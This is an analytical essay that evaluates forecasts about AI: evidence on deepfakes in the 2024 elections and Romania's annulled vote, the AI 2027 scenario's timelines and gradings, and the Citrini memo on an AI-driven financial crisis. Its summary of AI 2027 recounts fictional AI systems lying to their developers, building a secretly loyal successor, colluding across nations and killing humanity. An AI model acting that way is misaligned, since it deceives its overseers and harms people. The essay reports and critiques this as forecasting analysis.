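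The Turing Institute's researchers were more careful than the headlines and cautioned against fears that AI would directly affect election results, according to Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024). TechInformed reports that they had found AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023 (17%), and no clear evidence that it had changed a result.

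Those figures give a rough base rate. If AI changed none of 112 results, Laplace's rule puts the chance of its changing the next one at 1/114, or just under 1%. Over fifty more elections, the chance of at least one changed result is about 31%, and of at least three about 3%. Someone who expected AI to improve quickly would reject past elections as a fair guide. Still, the Forum's forecast about "several economies" was much bolder than a forecast of a single upset somewhere in the world.

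### What researchers found afterwards

Deepfakes can be widely used without changing or discrediting an election result, and most of the evidence is about their use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They judged whether each case was meant to deceive voters and, if so, estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI.

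Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice. Each of the 39 deceptive items could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. One of them turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

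Kapoor and Narayanan also cite counts of "cheap fakes", made with ordinary edits such as slowing a speech down or cutting out a word. Cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI content in the misinformation that the News Literacy Project recorded about the US election, and over 20 times as common in Bangladesh.

The cost comparison is less convincing for fakes made in bulk, since using AI to make a thousand of them could save hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that spreading a falsehood and persuading people of it were always harder than making it. AI doesn't make it cheaper to reach people, and those who accept the falsehood mostly agree with it already.

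A bigger problem is that the database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and good AI-written text may go unnoticed. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that entries may be missing, but point out that a similar database from the German Marshall Fund lists only 133 entries over a slightly longer period. They were also evaluating their own forecast that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse".

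The Turing Institute's researchers followed several elections as they happened, using news reports and other public sources. They confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Such counts depend on what qualifies as a case. A separate study involving the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) found 14 AI cases in France alone between January and mid-July, based on 482 news articles.

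Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a law firm's summary of the Turing Institute's report, quotes the report as calling the volume of AI-generated content in the US election "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate". Data analysts working for the institute also traced how three prominent deepfakes spread. The ten most influential accounts that shared a parody video of Kamala Harris all belonged to well-known right-leaning figures, with no sign of bots, and sharing peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. Another deepfake showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Four of its ten most influential sharers were news or fact-checking organisations, which spread it further by reporting that it was fake. Both cases support Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution.

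In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told a UK parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the institute had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI had meaningfully affected any 2024 election result. The main reasons Stockwell gave were that there were few AI fakes and that the people who saw them already agreed with their politics. Two of the biggest false stories of the US campaign, about people eating pets and about hurricane relief, didn't depend on AI, as the security expert Bruce Schneier said in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

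AI did harm people in other ways. Deepfake pornography targeted female British politicians, and Stockwell thinks more cases could discourage women from standing for office. Suspicion of AI also caused trouble when the content or person was real. Some Americans claimed that Joe Biden's televised address about leaving the race was AI-generated. A profile picture that looked edited started a rumour that a British candidate didn't exist, and the candidate then received abuse. The Forum's report had anticipated that merely raising the question of fabrication might be enough to cause trouble. The study *Don't Panic Yet* adds that alarmist talk about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy.

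### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. On 4 December the authorities declassified intelligence notes about the campaign. On 6 December the court annulled the whole election on its own initiative, while Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round (International IDEA, *Constitutional Court annuls presidential election*, 2024).

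A forecast that "a court will annul a national election in 2024" would therefore have come true, but it is much less clear whether AI caused the annulment.

The unanimous ruling, *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024*, mentions AI only in general terms. It reports that, according to the intelligence notes, voters were manipulated through the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI. It also sets out a principle that candidates must use AI openly. It doesn't identify any video, image, text or account made with AI.

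The court's specific findings were instead that one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion that exploited social media algorithms, and that campaign material for the candidate lacked the labels the law requires on election advertising. The court also found that the candidate had declared a campaign budget of zero, which didn't fit the size of the campaign.

Some summaries made AI more prominent than the ruling did. OSW's *Romania* (2024), from a Polish research centre, says the court stated that Georgescu had used AI to manipulate the campaign. The ruling attributes that allegation to the intelligence notes and never names Georgescu. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, also presents the improper use of AI as a finding of the court.

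The new fear in 2024 was about synthetic content that anyone could make. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media are also AI on a broad definition, but platforms had used them for years.

The evidence that manipulation of any kind changed the result is also thin. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, declined to judge the facts of the case in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). It wrote that a court should annul an election only if irregularities may have affected the outcome, and must not rely solely on classified intelligence. It also accepted that the effect of campaign violations on votes is hard to quantify. The Romanian court did not estimate how many votes had changed, and it cited little besides intelligence notes, which were public by then. Romania Insider judged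 in *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* (2025) that the ruling breached most of the commission's principles.

Courts also annul elections for reasons unrelated to AI. The Venice Commission mentions Ukraine in 2004, where the Supreme Court found widespread fraud, and Austria in 2016, where officials had released early results and mishandled postal votes.

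Romania's electoral system temporarily failed at part of its basic work, producing a president on schedule. The incumbent, Klaus Iohannis, stayed on past the end of his term until he resigned in February 2025, and an acting president then served until the rerun in May. The Forum's warning counts as partly correct here, because it covered false information of every kind and the court found that voters had been misinformed. But the Forum had said "several" countries, and Romania is only one. Bangladesh, which was on the Forum's list, also lost its newly elected government in August 2024, but to protests that began over quotas for government jobs. The Forum's two years ended in January 2026 without the wider disruption it had warned of.

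### Why the disruption was limited

The simplest explanation is that forecasters overstated the threat. In January 2024 a robocall with a cloned version of Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reports that the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make. If fakes were that quick and cheap to make but still uncommon, the people who wanted to influence elections probably saw little value in them.

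The robocall also supports the view that defences worked. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which may have deterred others. Carr and Köhler (2024) found in *AI-pocalypse Now?* that AI disinformation was "both less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected", and noted that the robocall and a set of deepfakes in Taiwan were quickly exposed. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the US campaign. The warnings may have prompted some of these precautions.

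The Turing Institute's counts can't show which of these explanations is right, because they include only fakes that went viral. A fake that a platform removed within minutes wouldn't be counted. Platforms' records of what they blocked would help, and the institute has recommended a law that would give researchers access to platform data.

Small effects would also be hard to detect. In one survey, 48% of Americans said that political deepfakes had influenced their vote, but people are poor judges of what changed their minds. Even a well-run experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect a one-point difference in support between people who saw a fake and people who didn't. A single point can decide a close election, so AI might have changed a result without anybody being able to show it. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that AI had some influence, but not of forecasts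 of radical disruption or state collapse, which people would have noticed.

The forecast date may also have been too early. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, describes new problems in the elections of 2025, including attempts to reduce turnout, more sophisticated disinformation and false material planted for chatbots to repeat. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* puts more emphasis on the risk of persuasion in conversation. It reports that AI changes attitudes most when developers train it to persuade or instruct it to supply a lot of information, and argues that propagandists are close to being able to do this at scale. A chatbot that argues with each voter separately would partly solve the distribution problem, provided people chose to talk to it.

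Each explanation leads to a different expectation about later elections:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Forecasters overstated the threat | AI fakes have little effect even where platforms and regulators do nothing about them |
| Defences worked | Platforms' records show many blocked attempts, and trouble grows where they relax their rules |
| Effects are hard to measure | Very large experiments find changes in votes that ordinary surveys miss |
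| The date was early | The same experiments and counts, repeated with newer AI, show larger effects each time |

The worst predictions for 2024 probably failed because they overstated the threat, since cheap fakes (media manipulated without AI) were plentiful and didn't bring down electoral systems either. The evidence on persuasion is too limited to rule out larger effects later.

### The US midterms of November 2026

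The congressional elections of November 2026 were a harder test because AI was much better and defences were possibly weaker. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported in April that most state laws on political deepfakes require campaigns to disclose their use of AI but do not limit it. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, said legislators would be "addressing yesterday's problems". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology urged social media platforms to renew the election safety commitments they had made in 2024.

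If those commitments had kept the 2024 election calm, a campaign without them should have gone worse. The April report shows that deepfakes were circulating widely, but it came seven months before the vote, so it can't show whether they changed any result. A fair comparison with 2024 would count viral cases by the Turing Institute's method and measure how common cheap fakes were alongside them. It would also need to check whether AI-generated material led any court to overturn a result or any official to refuse to certify one. If deepfakes were far more common than in 2024 and officials still certified the results as usual, that would be good evidence that elections can withstand a lot of them.

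## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which an American company builds superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best human at every mental task, by December 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and the group behind the scenario is called the AI Futures Project. Unlike the best-known warnings about the 2024 elections, which gave readers almost nothing to measure, the scenario has numbers for most of its stages, and the group has graded them twice. The grades mostly concern technology, because the story's main political events fall later and are harder to test.

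### From coding agents to superintelligence

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses each AI model to speed up research on the next. By early 2026 its software research runs 50% faster than it would without AI. In January 2027 it runs three times as fast, by June ten times, and by September about fifty times. The web version, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, lists four milestones for the faster of its two endings:

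| Milestone | Date in the story |
|---|---|
| AI does any coding task in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and more cheaply | March 2027 |
| AI does the same for every mental task in AI research | August 2027 |
| AI is vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 |
| AI is much better than the best human at every mental task | December 2027 |

AI 2027 bases its dates up to the end of 2026 largely on extending trends in computing power and test scores. The later dates depend on how much AI speeds up its own development, which its authors call much less predictable. They thought the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. At the slowest of those rates, that progress would take until the end of 2031.

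### What happens to governments

In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee votes 6–4 on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has one ending for each result.

If the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor that is secretly loyal to it. Senior officials come to rely on this successor for advice, and it makes the real decisions, but nothing visibly fails. Leaders keep their posts, tax revenue soars, and politics becomes less partisan. In 2029, the US and Chinese AI systems use a peace treaty as cover for colluding, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

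If the committee votes to slow down, researchers catch Agent-4 lying and replace it with safer models. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close rival AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials takes control of the AI. The November 2028 presidential election goes ahead, and both major parties get equal access to the AI's advice. Around 2030, a bloodless coup overthrows the Chinese government, and countries join a world government under obvious American control.

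Neither ending of *AI 2027* contains an institutional breakdown in 2027. Even the labour market holds up that year, with unemployment only one percentage point higher in October than a year before. In the first ending, the government is closer to the state that Kulveit and colleagues imagined, which runs well but no longer answers to its citizens, until AI kills humanity in 2030. In the second, the Chinese state falls around 2030 while American elections continue. People who cite *AI 2027* as a forecast that institutions will collapse in 2027 are wrong about the date and mostly wrong about the event.

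### How likely the authors thought 2027 was

The scenario gives no overall probability for its date. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been the authors' modal (single most likely) year for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for the first milestone alone.

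A most likely year can still be unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances (the figures are invented):

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 11% | 48% |
| 2030 | 9% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | |

This forecaster could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year, yet would expect to be wrong about it more than four times in five.

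A story has to be set in some year, so choosing the one considered most likely was reasonable. But a year in the title looks like a deadline, and nearly a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, more than seven months before the note appeared.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that one of the group's models, run with Lifland's estimates, gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder (the first milestone) by the end of 2027. After the group fixed errors in the model, the chance fell to about 30%, and the median moved 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029. Almost all of that shift came from the fixes.

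### A curve that reaches infinity from any starting point

The model extended METR's measurements of AI's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The AI Futures Project used an 80% success rate and started from a 15-minute horizon, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. It gave roughly 40% of the weight to exponential growth and another 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

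In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what the second curve implies. Successive doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on, and all of them together take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. After t months the horizon is

15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.58,

which is infinite at t = 45. This is von Foerster's population formula with k at 6.58 instead of 0.99. The starting horizon only multiplies the result and has no effect on the date of the infinity. It hardly affects the date of the milestone either. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years. Taking that as 20,000 working hours, and leaving out the extra speed that the model adds for AI-assisted research, the waits are:

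| Starting horizon | Months to a ten-year horizon, shrinking doubling times | Months, constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 | 73 |
| 1 second | 42 | 117 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45 | 234 |

An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks in 2025 would be about eight months behind one that could manage 15-minute tasks. When someone ran the group's actual simulation with the 15-nanosecond starting point, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because the simulation also included curves that depend on the starting point.

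The time until the curve reaches infinity is the first doubling time divided by the rate at which doubling times shrink. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and after 30 months if each took 15% less. The forecasters fixed the rate at 10%, with no range and little explanation. They did give a range of 2.5 to 9 months for the first doubling time, which alone puts infinity anywhere from 25 to 90 months away.

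titotal also fitted two different curves to METR's eleven data points. Both matched the data closely, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, put the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to 2035 or never. One of these was the group's own accelerating curve with the median estimates of another of its forecasters, who thought a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough. It reached that level in mid-2026. The tasks of 12 to 24 hours that Wiblin reported for that summer fall far short of this. This version of the curve has therefore failed, though the slower ones haven't.

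Some of the other faults were plain mistakes. The website's best-known graph of the forecast didn't come from the forecasting model, and it left out METR's two earliest data points. The code also implied that AI research was much slower in 2022 than the forecasters believed.

### The reply and the new model

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500, corrected the mistakes and rejected most of the other criticisms. It argued more generally that everyone who plans a career or a policy guesses when advanced AI will arrive, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. It agreed that many curves fit the data.

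On the main dispute, the group said it should have given more weight to accelerating growth. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. The group argued that an AI able to do everything people can do, at any length, would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. It also argued that a 1,000-year task requires nearly the same skills as a 2,000-year task, so later doublings of the horizon should be easier than earlier ones.

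The first argument is sound, since an infinite horizon would only mean that the AI had run out of tasks at which people beat it. But this supports acceleration at some stage, not a 10% rate or a start in 2025. On the original curve, the horizon rises from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, which is hard to explain when developing a new model takes months. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi was grateful for the substance of titotal's work but thought its standards were too strict in several places. That seems fair for a forecast offered as exploratory, but less so given how many people read it as the product of rigorous modelling.

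In December 2025 the group released a new model that simulates AI speeding up its own development, from coding to superintelligence. The model still used METR's time horizon to forecast when coding would be fully automated. By August 2026 the group regarded this as a serious weakness, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does. They added two other forecasting methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, their favourite, based on how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

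A simple version of the programming method takes the speed-up, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's best guesses in August were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and full automation at a speed-up of 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. There is no infinity in this calculation, and the starting point matters again:

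| Speed-up in August 2026 | Months to a speed-up of 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (the low end of a METR study) | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 (a survey of Anthropic's staff) | 13 | September 2027 |

METR thought its estimate of the speed-up was too low, because programmers who find AI useful were less willing to take part in its study. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate it. The range of estimates still shows that uncertainty about the present speed-up alone is enough to move the forecast date by two and a half years.

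Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he chose the inputs for each, though he says he guessed them before seeing the results.

### Grading the technology

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports the result as a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress on schedule and 0.5 means half the predicted speed.

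The valuation of OpenAI shows how a multiplier can be worked out. Investors valued the company at $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the story the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so the multiplier is 2/6, or about 0.33. Other indicators gave very different results:

| Indicator | Prediction | Outcome |
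|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | Best score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Coding time horizon | An accelerating curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The time horizon has two grades because the forecast existed in two versions. The grade for judging what readers were told is 0.66, because progress was well behind the mistaken graph that the group had shown to the public. The grade for testing the model itself is 1.04, because progress was slightly ahead of a central run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027.

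Overall, the group put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, giving equal weight to each of five categories of prediction. Averaging all 15 predictions individually would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%. The individual average is higher because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. With invented figures, suppose those seven averaged 95% and the predictions in each of the other four categories averaged 57.5%. The mean of all 15 is then 75%, but the mean of the five categories is 65%, because computing power makes up a fifth of the total instead of nearly half. The group chose the method that gave a lower figure because it cared more about what AI could do than about how many chips companies had bought. That was a good reason, but a reader who sees only "65%" can't tell that the choice lowered the figure by ten points or more.

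The scenario's takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, runs through 2027, beginning about 21 months after publication and ending after about 33. Dividing both figures by the 0.65 multiplier gives 32 and 51 months, which puts the takeoff between December 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

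In August 2026 the authors graded the scenario again and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, with 75% as a working figure. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress had sped up since February, because they had also changed the list of predictions they graded. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench result, which would raise the average. They also dropped the predictions about computing power for late 2025, which would probably lower it, so the net effect is unclear.

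More predictions can be checked at the end of 2026, including annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company, and a time horizon of about three working weeks on the central run. The AI Futures Project expected that, even with these results, it would be hard to be confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

### When a revised date is still a forecast

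The group's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with later medians |
| July 2025 | An updated model puts the median for a superhuman coder 1.5 years later |
| Winter 2025–26 | Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation is late 2029, Lifland's the early 2030s |
| By April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
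| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again |

Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, and a date that never moved would be more suspicious than this one. The group's changes also went both ways, which counts in its favour. If every revision had pushed the date back by a year, readers could have predicted the next one, and the forecasters should already have made it. The group has left the old version online, with dated notes on what it changed.

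Kokotajlo's median moved more than a year earlier in a few months, faster than even Wiblin's dates moved, so it is too unstable to support a plan that depends on a particular year.

Scoring only the latest version of a forecast protects earlier versions from being counted as wrong. The 2025 forecasts should still be scored against their own deadlines. If no superhuman coder exists by the end of 2027, that will count against the original 55% and, less heavily, against the corrected 30%, whatever Kokotajlo expects by then.

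The pace multiplier creates a similar risk, because it can make any shortfall look like a delay. Scoring progress at 0.65 assumes that the world is following the same path more slowly, and leaves out the possibility that AI gets very good at coding and then stalls on the judgement that research requires. But the multiplier can also be used to test the scenario. At a constant pace the predicted date doesn't change, so if the date keeps moving later, the pace is falling. If nobody has fully automated coding by mid-2030, progress up to then will have been at most a third as fast as the scenario predicted, and it would be more accurate to call the scenario wrong than late.

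Two other changes make the forecasts harder to score. The group now forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful for coding that a company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it. This is a slightly lower bar than the "superhuman coder" forecast in 2025, so the two dates aren't strictly comparable. Since August, the group has also made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible.

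Meanwhile, they are campaigning to prevent that condition from being met. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they want the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. If such an agreement demonstrably held companies back, a late arrival would not count against the forecast. Delays from ordinary causes, such as a chip shortage or an unexpectedly hard research problem, should still count as misses.

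### The political half of the story

The first grading tested no prediction about how a government, court or election would perform, because the story has few political events before mid-2026. The nearest it came was a sentence in which the company reassures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests. The second grading covered a little more:

| Claim | Assessment in August 2026 |
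|---|---|
| By mid-2026 China's leaders begin to nationalise AI research and pool its computing power | Apparently hasn't happened |
| By mid-2026 the leading company can protect its systems against top criminal hackers and insiders | Not reached, though perhaps closer for the models themselves |
| The public comes to see AI as a major national problem | No progress in the chosen survey, and the largest error in the grading |

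All three claims fell short, while the technology advanced at about three quarters of the predicted pace. Three claims are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the authors think people do talk about AI more than they did a year earlier, despite the survey result. Kokotajlo later suggested that public awareness perhaps shouldn't have counted towards the pace, since AI improves just as fast whether or not people notice. That is right for a forecast of technology, but excluding public awareness from a forecast of politics would remove one of the few measurements available. It matters there because, in the scenario, public anger drives Congress to act in October 2027.

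If AI 2027's technical forecasts prove accurate, its political forecasts become more likely only because their preconditions do. Suppose the technical forecasts have a 50% chance of coming true, and the political ones have a 10% chance if they do. The chance of both is 5%. If the technology then arrives on time, that chance rises to 10%, but the political forecasts are still 90% likely to be wrong. The political forecasts also rest on a different kind of evidence. The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and an event like the scenario's 6–4 vote can't be extrapolated from a trend. They compare their task to predicting how a world war in 2027 would go, and say they aren't particularly attached to this version of events.

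The ending in which the AI takes over would also be hard to recognise, because officials see a booming economy and get helpful advice until 2030, and they dismiss the people who warn them. The steps before the vote are easier to check: a leak that leads to congressional subpoenas, and a joint committee of company leaders and officials. The forced merger of rival AI projects in the other ending is also easier to check.

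These events can't simply be delayed along with the technology, because elections have fixed dates. At 75% of the predicted pace, the Oversight Committee would form in August 2028, during the presidential campaign, instead of in October 2027. In the slower ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and helps bring about the treaty with China that rescues the Vice President's campaign. At 75% of the pace, it would arrive in April 2029, after a new president had taken office.

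## The Citrini scenario of an AI-driven financial crisis in 2028

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is a fictional memo, dated 30 June 2028, that looks back on a financial crisis caused by AI. In it, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. AI works as well in this scenario as in *AI 2027*, where the economy booms, but here its success harms the economy.

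James van Geelen, founder of the American investment research firm Citrini, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur, published the memo usually known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on 22 February 2026. Shah suggested the idea, and they developed it together. They state at the start that the memo is "a scenario, not a prediction".

### From office layoffs to a credit crisis

The scenario starts in the software industry, where by late 2025 a developer using AI coding agents can copy a typical business program in weeks. Customers therefore threaten to build their own software and demand discounts. Software companies also charge per user, so a client that lays off 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. The software companies respond by cutting their own staff and spending the savings on AI.

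Other employers of office workers do the same. In Citrini's example, a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, while its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. A recession doesn't reduce the demand for AI, because companies buy AI to save money.

In 2027 AI agents also start doing people's shopping. They check every seller instead of defaulting to a familiar app, which ruins delivery apps, travel sites and other businesses that depend on customers' habits. The agents avoid card fees of 2% to 3% by paying in stablecoins, digital currencies whose value is tied to ordinary money.

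In the scenario, spending falls as office workers lose their jobs, because they hold half of all jobs but account for about 75% of discretionary spending. A product manager who earned $180,000 now drives for Uber for $45,000, and the extra drivers push down pay for existing ones. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters, but by the second quarter of 2027 the country is in recession.

The crisis then reaches private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. Many of these loans went to software companies on the assumption that their subscription income would last. The software loans begin to default in the third quarter of 2027. Life insurers hold a lot of this debt, and regulators make them either raise more capital or sell assets in a falling market. Share prices crash in November.

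The crisis then spreads to mortgages. By June 2028, home values in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year, and borrowers with excellent credit records are starting to miss payments. The government has less money to help because it mostly taxes wages, and labour's share of GDP has dropped from 56% in 2024 to 46%. Federal revenue is 12% below projections.

Very little in the scenario is institutional breakdown. Mortgage arrears are still far below their 2008 level, the government can pay its debts, and a presidential election is approaching on schedule. Citrini writes that "repricing is not the same as collapse". The nearest thing to a breakdown is in the private credit market, which is seizing up by late 2027.

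### The market fall of 23 February 2026

The memo came out on a Sunday. The next day the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7%. TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* called the memo the primary reason. The Associated Press's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) blamed tariffs and fears about AI, and did not mention the memo. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

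Individual shares give a better idea of its effect. The figures and most of the explanations below come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026):

| Company | Fall that day | Named as a loser in the memo? | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes | Fear that AI would reduce spending by high earners |
| Capital One | 8.8% | Yes | The same |
| KKR, an investment firm | 8.9% | Yes | Weak software shares, after the lender Blue Owl restricted withdrawals |
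| IBM | 13.1% | No | News that Anthropic's Claude could modernise old COBOL programs |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | No | A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| Nike | 3.6% | No | Tariffs on imports |

The reported reason for the two card companies' fall is Citrini's argument, so the memo probably caused much of that fall. The memo explains less of KKR's fall and probably little of the fall in the other three.

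For weeks, investors had also been selling shares in companies threatened by AI. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported a 1.6% fall in the S&P 500 on 12 February, ten days before the memo appeared. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers, noted that the index opened roughly flat on 23 February and briefly rose, which would be odd if investors had panicked about the memo on Sunday night. The memo therefore caused a fall of at most about 1% in the whole market, and probably much less.

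### How a warning can help cause a crisis

A forecast about confidence can change what it forecasts. Suppose the true risk of a crisis is 5% plus half the risk people perceive (the figures are invented). If a frightening essay convinces everyone that the risk is 30%, the true risk becomes 20%. If people learn this and lower their estimate to 20%, the true risk falls to 15%, and so on until the perceived and true risks both settle at 10%. The essay therefore raises the risk of a crisis only temporarily.

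If each extra point of fear adds more than a point of real risk, fear and risk keep raising each other until the institution fails, as in Merton's example of the bank run.

Most of Citrini's chain looks more like the first case. In StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), a transcript of a Bloomberg Odd Lots podcast interview, van Geelen says that private credit isn't banking, since much of its money is locked up. But Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals the week before the memo, which shows that some private credit investors do ask for their money back early, and fear could spread faster in their funds.

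Employers can also bring about the job losses that people expect from AI. Van Geelen asks whether companies cut jobs because AI has improved or because investors like job cuts, and cites the payments company Block as a recent, debatable case. Workers laid off to please investors still lose their income, even if AI can't do their jobs.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compares the episode with Orson Welles's 1938 radio play, which convinced thousands of Americans that Martians had landed. Listeners were already anxious about the Depression and the threat of war, just as investors in February 2026 were already worried about tariffs and a possible attack on Iran. The comparison suggests that the memo mostly revealed existing nervousness, so the market's fall was poor evidence that the scenario was likely.

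### The dispute over the speed of adoption

Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply from a large trading firm, argues that AI that improves itself quickly won't necessarily spread quickly through the economy. Adoption of a new technology usually follows an S-curve, levelling off when the remaining users have less to gain. In survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, the share of people using AI daily at work was roughly stable. Job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year.

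Van Geelen replied that an S-curve measures how many people use a technology, whereas what matters here is how much it does for each of them. Nobody had to adopt spellcheck, because it appeared in software that people already had. He also pointed out that some of the job advertisements are for AI engineers, whose work could eventually replace other people's.

The first reply is partly right. Citadel Securities looked at how often people use AI, which does not show how much work they give it. Someone who asked a chatbot one question a day in 2024 and gives it a day's work in 2026 is a daily user in both years. The second reply is less convincing as a defence of the 2028 date, because if companies are hiring more engineers to build the replacements, the job losses are still some way off.

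Citadel Securities also argues that replacing office workers would take so much computing that the price of computing would rise until people were cheaper. In the memo, an AI agent does the work of the $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. On those figures, the price would have to rise 75-fold before the company saved money by rehiring her. It would reach that point much sooner if $200 doesn't cover the cost of the computing, and one of van Geelen's interviewers noted that AI companies lose money on some heavy users.

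### Would total spending fall?

The memo describes "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary households. Citadel Securities objects that this breaks the rules of accounting. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so if output rises, at least one of these must rise too. The owners of AI companies spend or invest some of their profits, even if they don't spend them all on goods and services.

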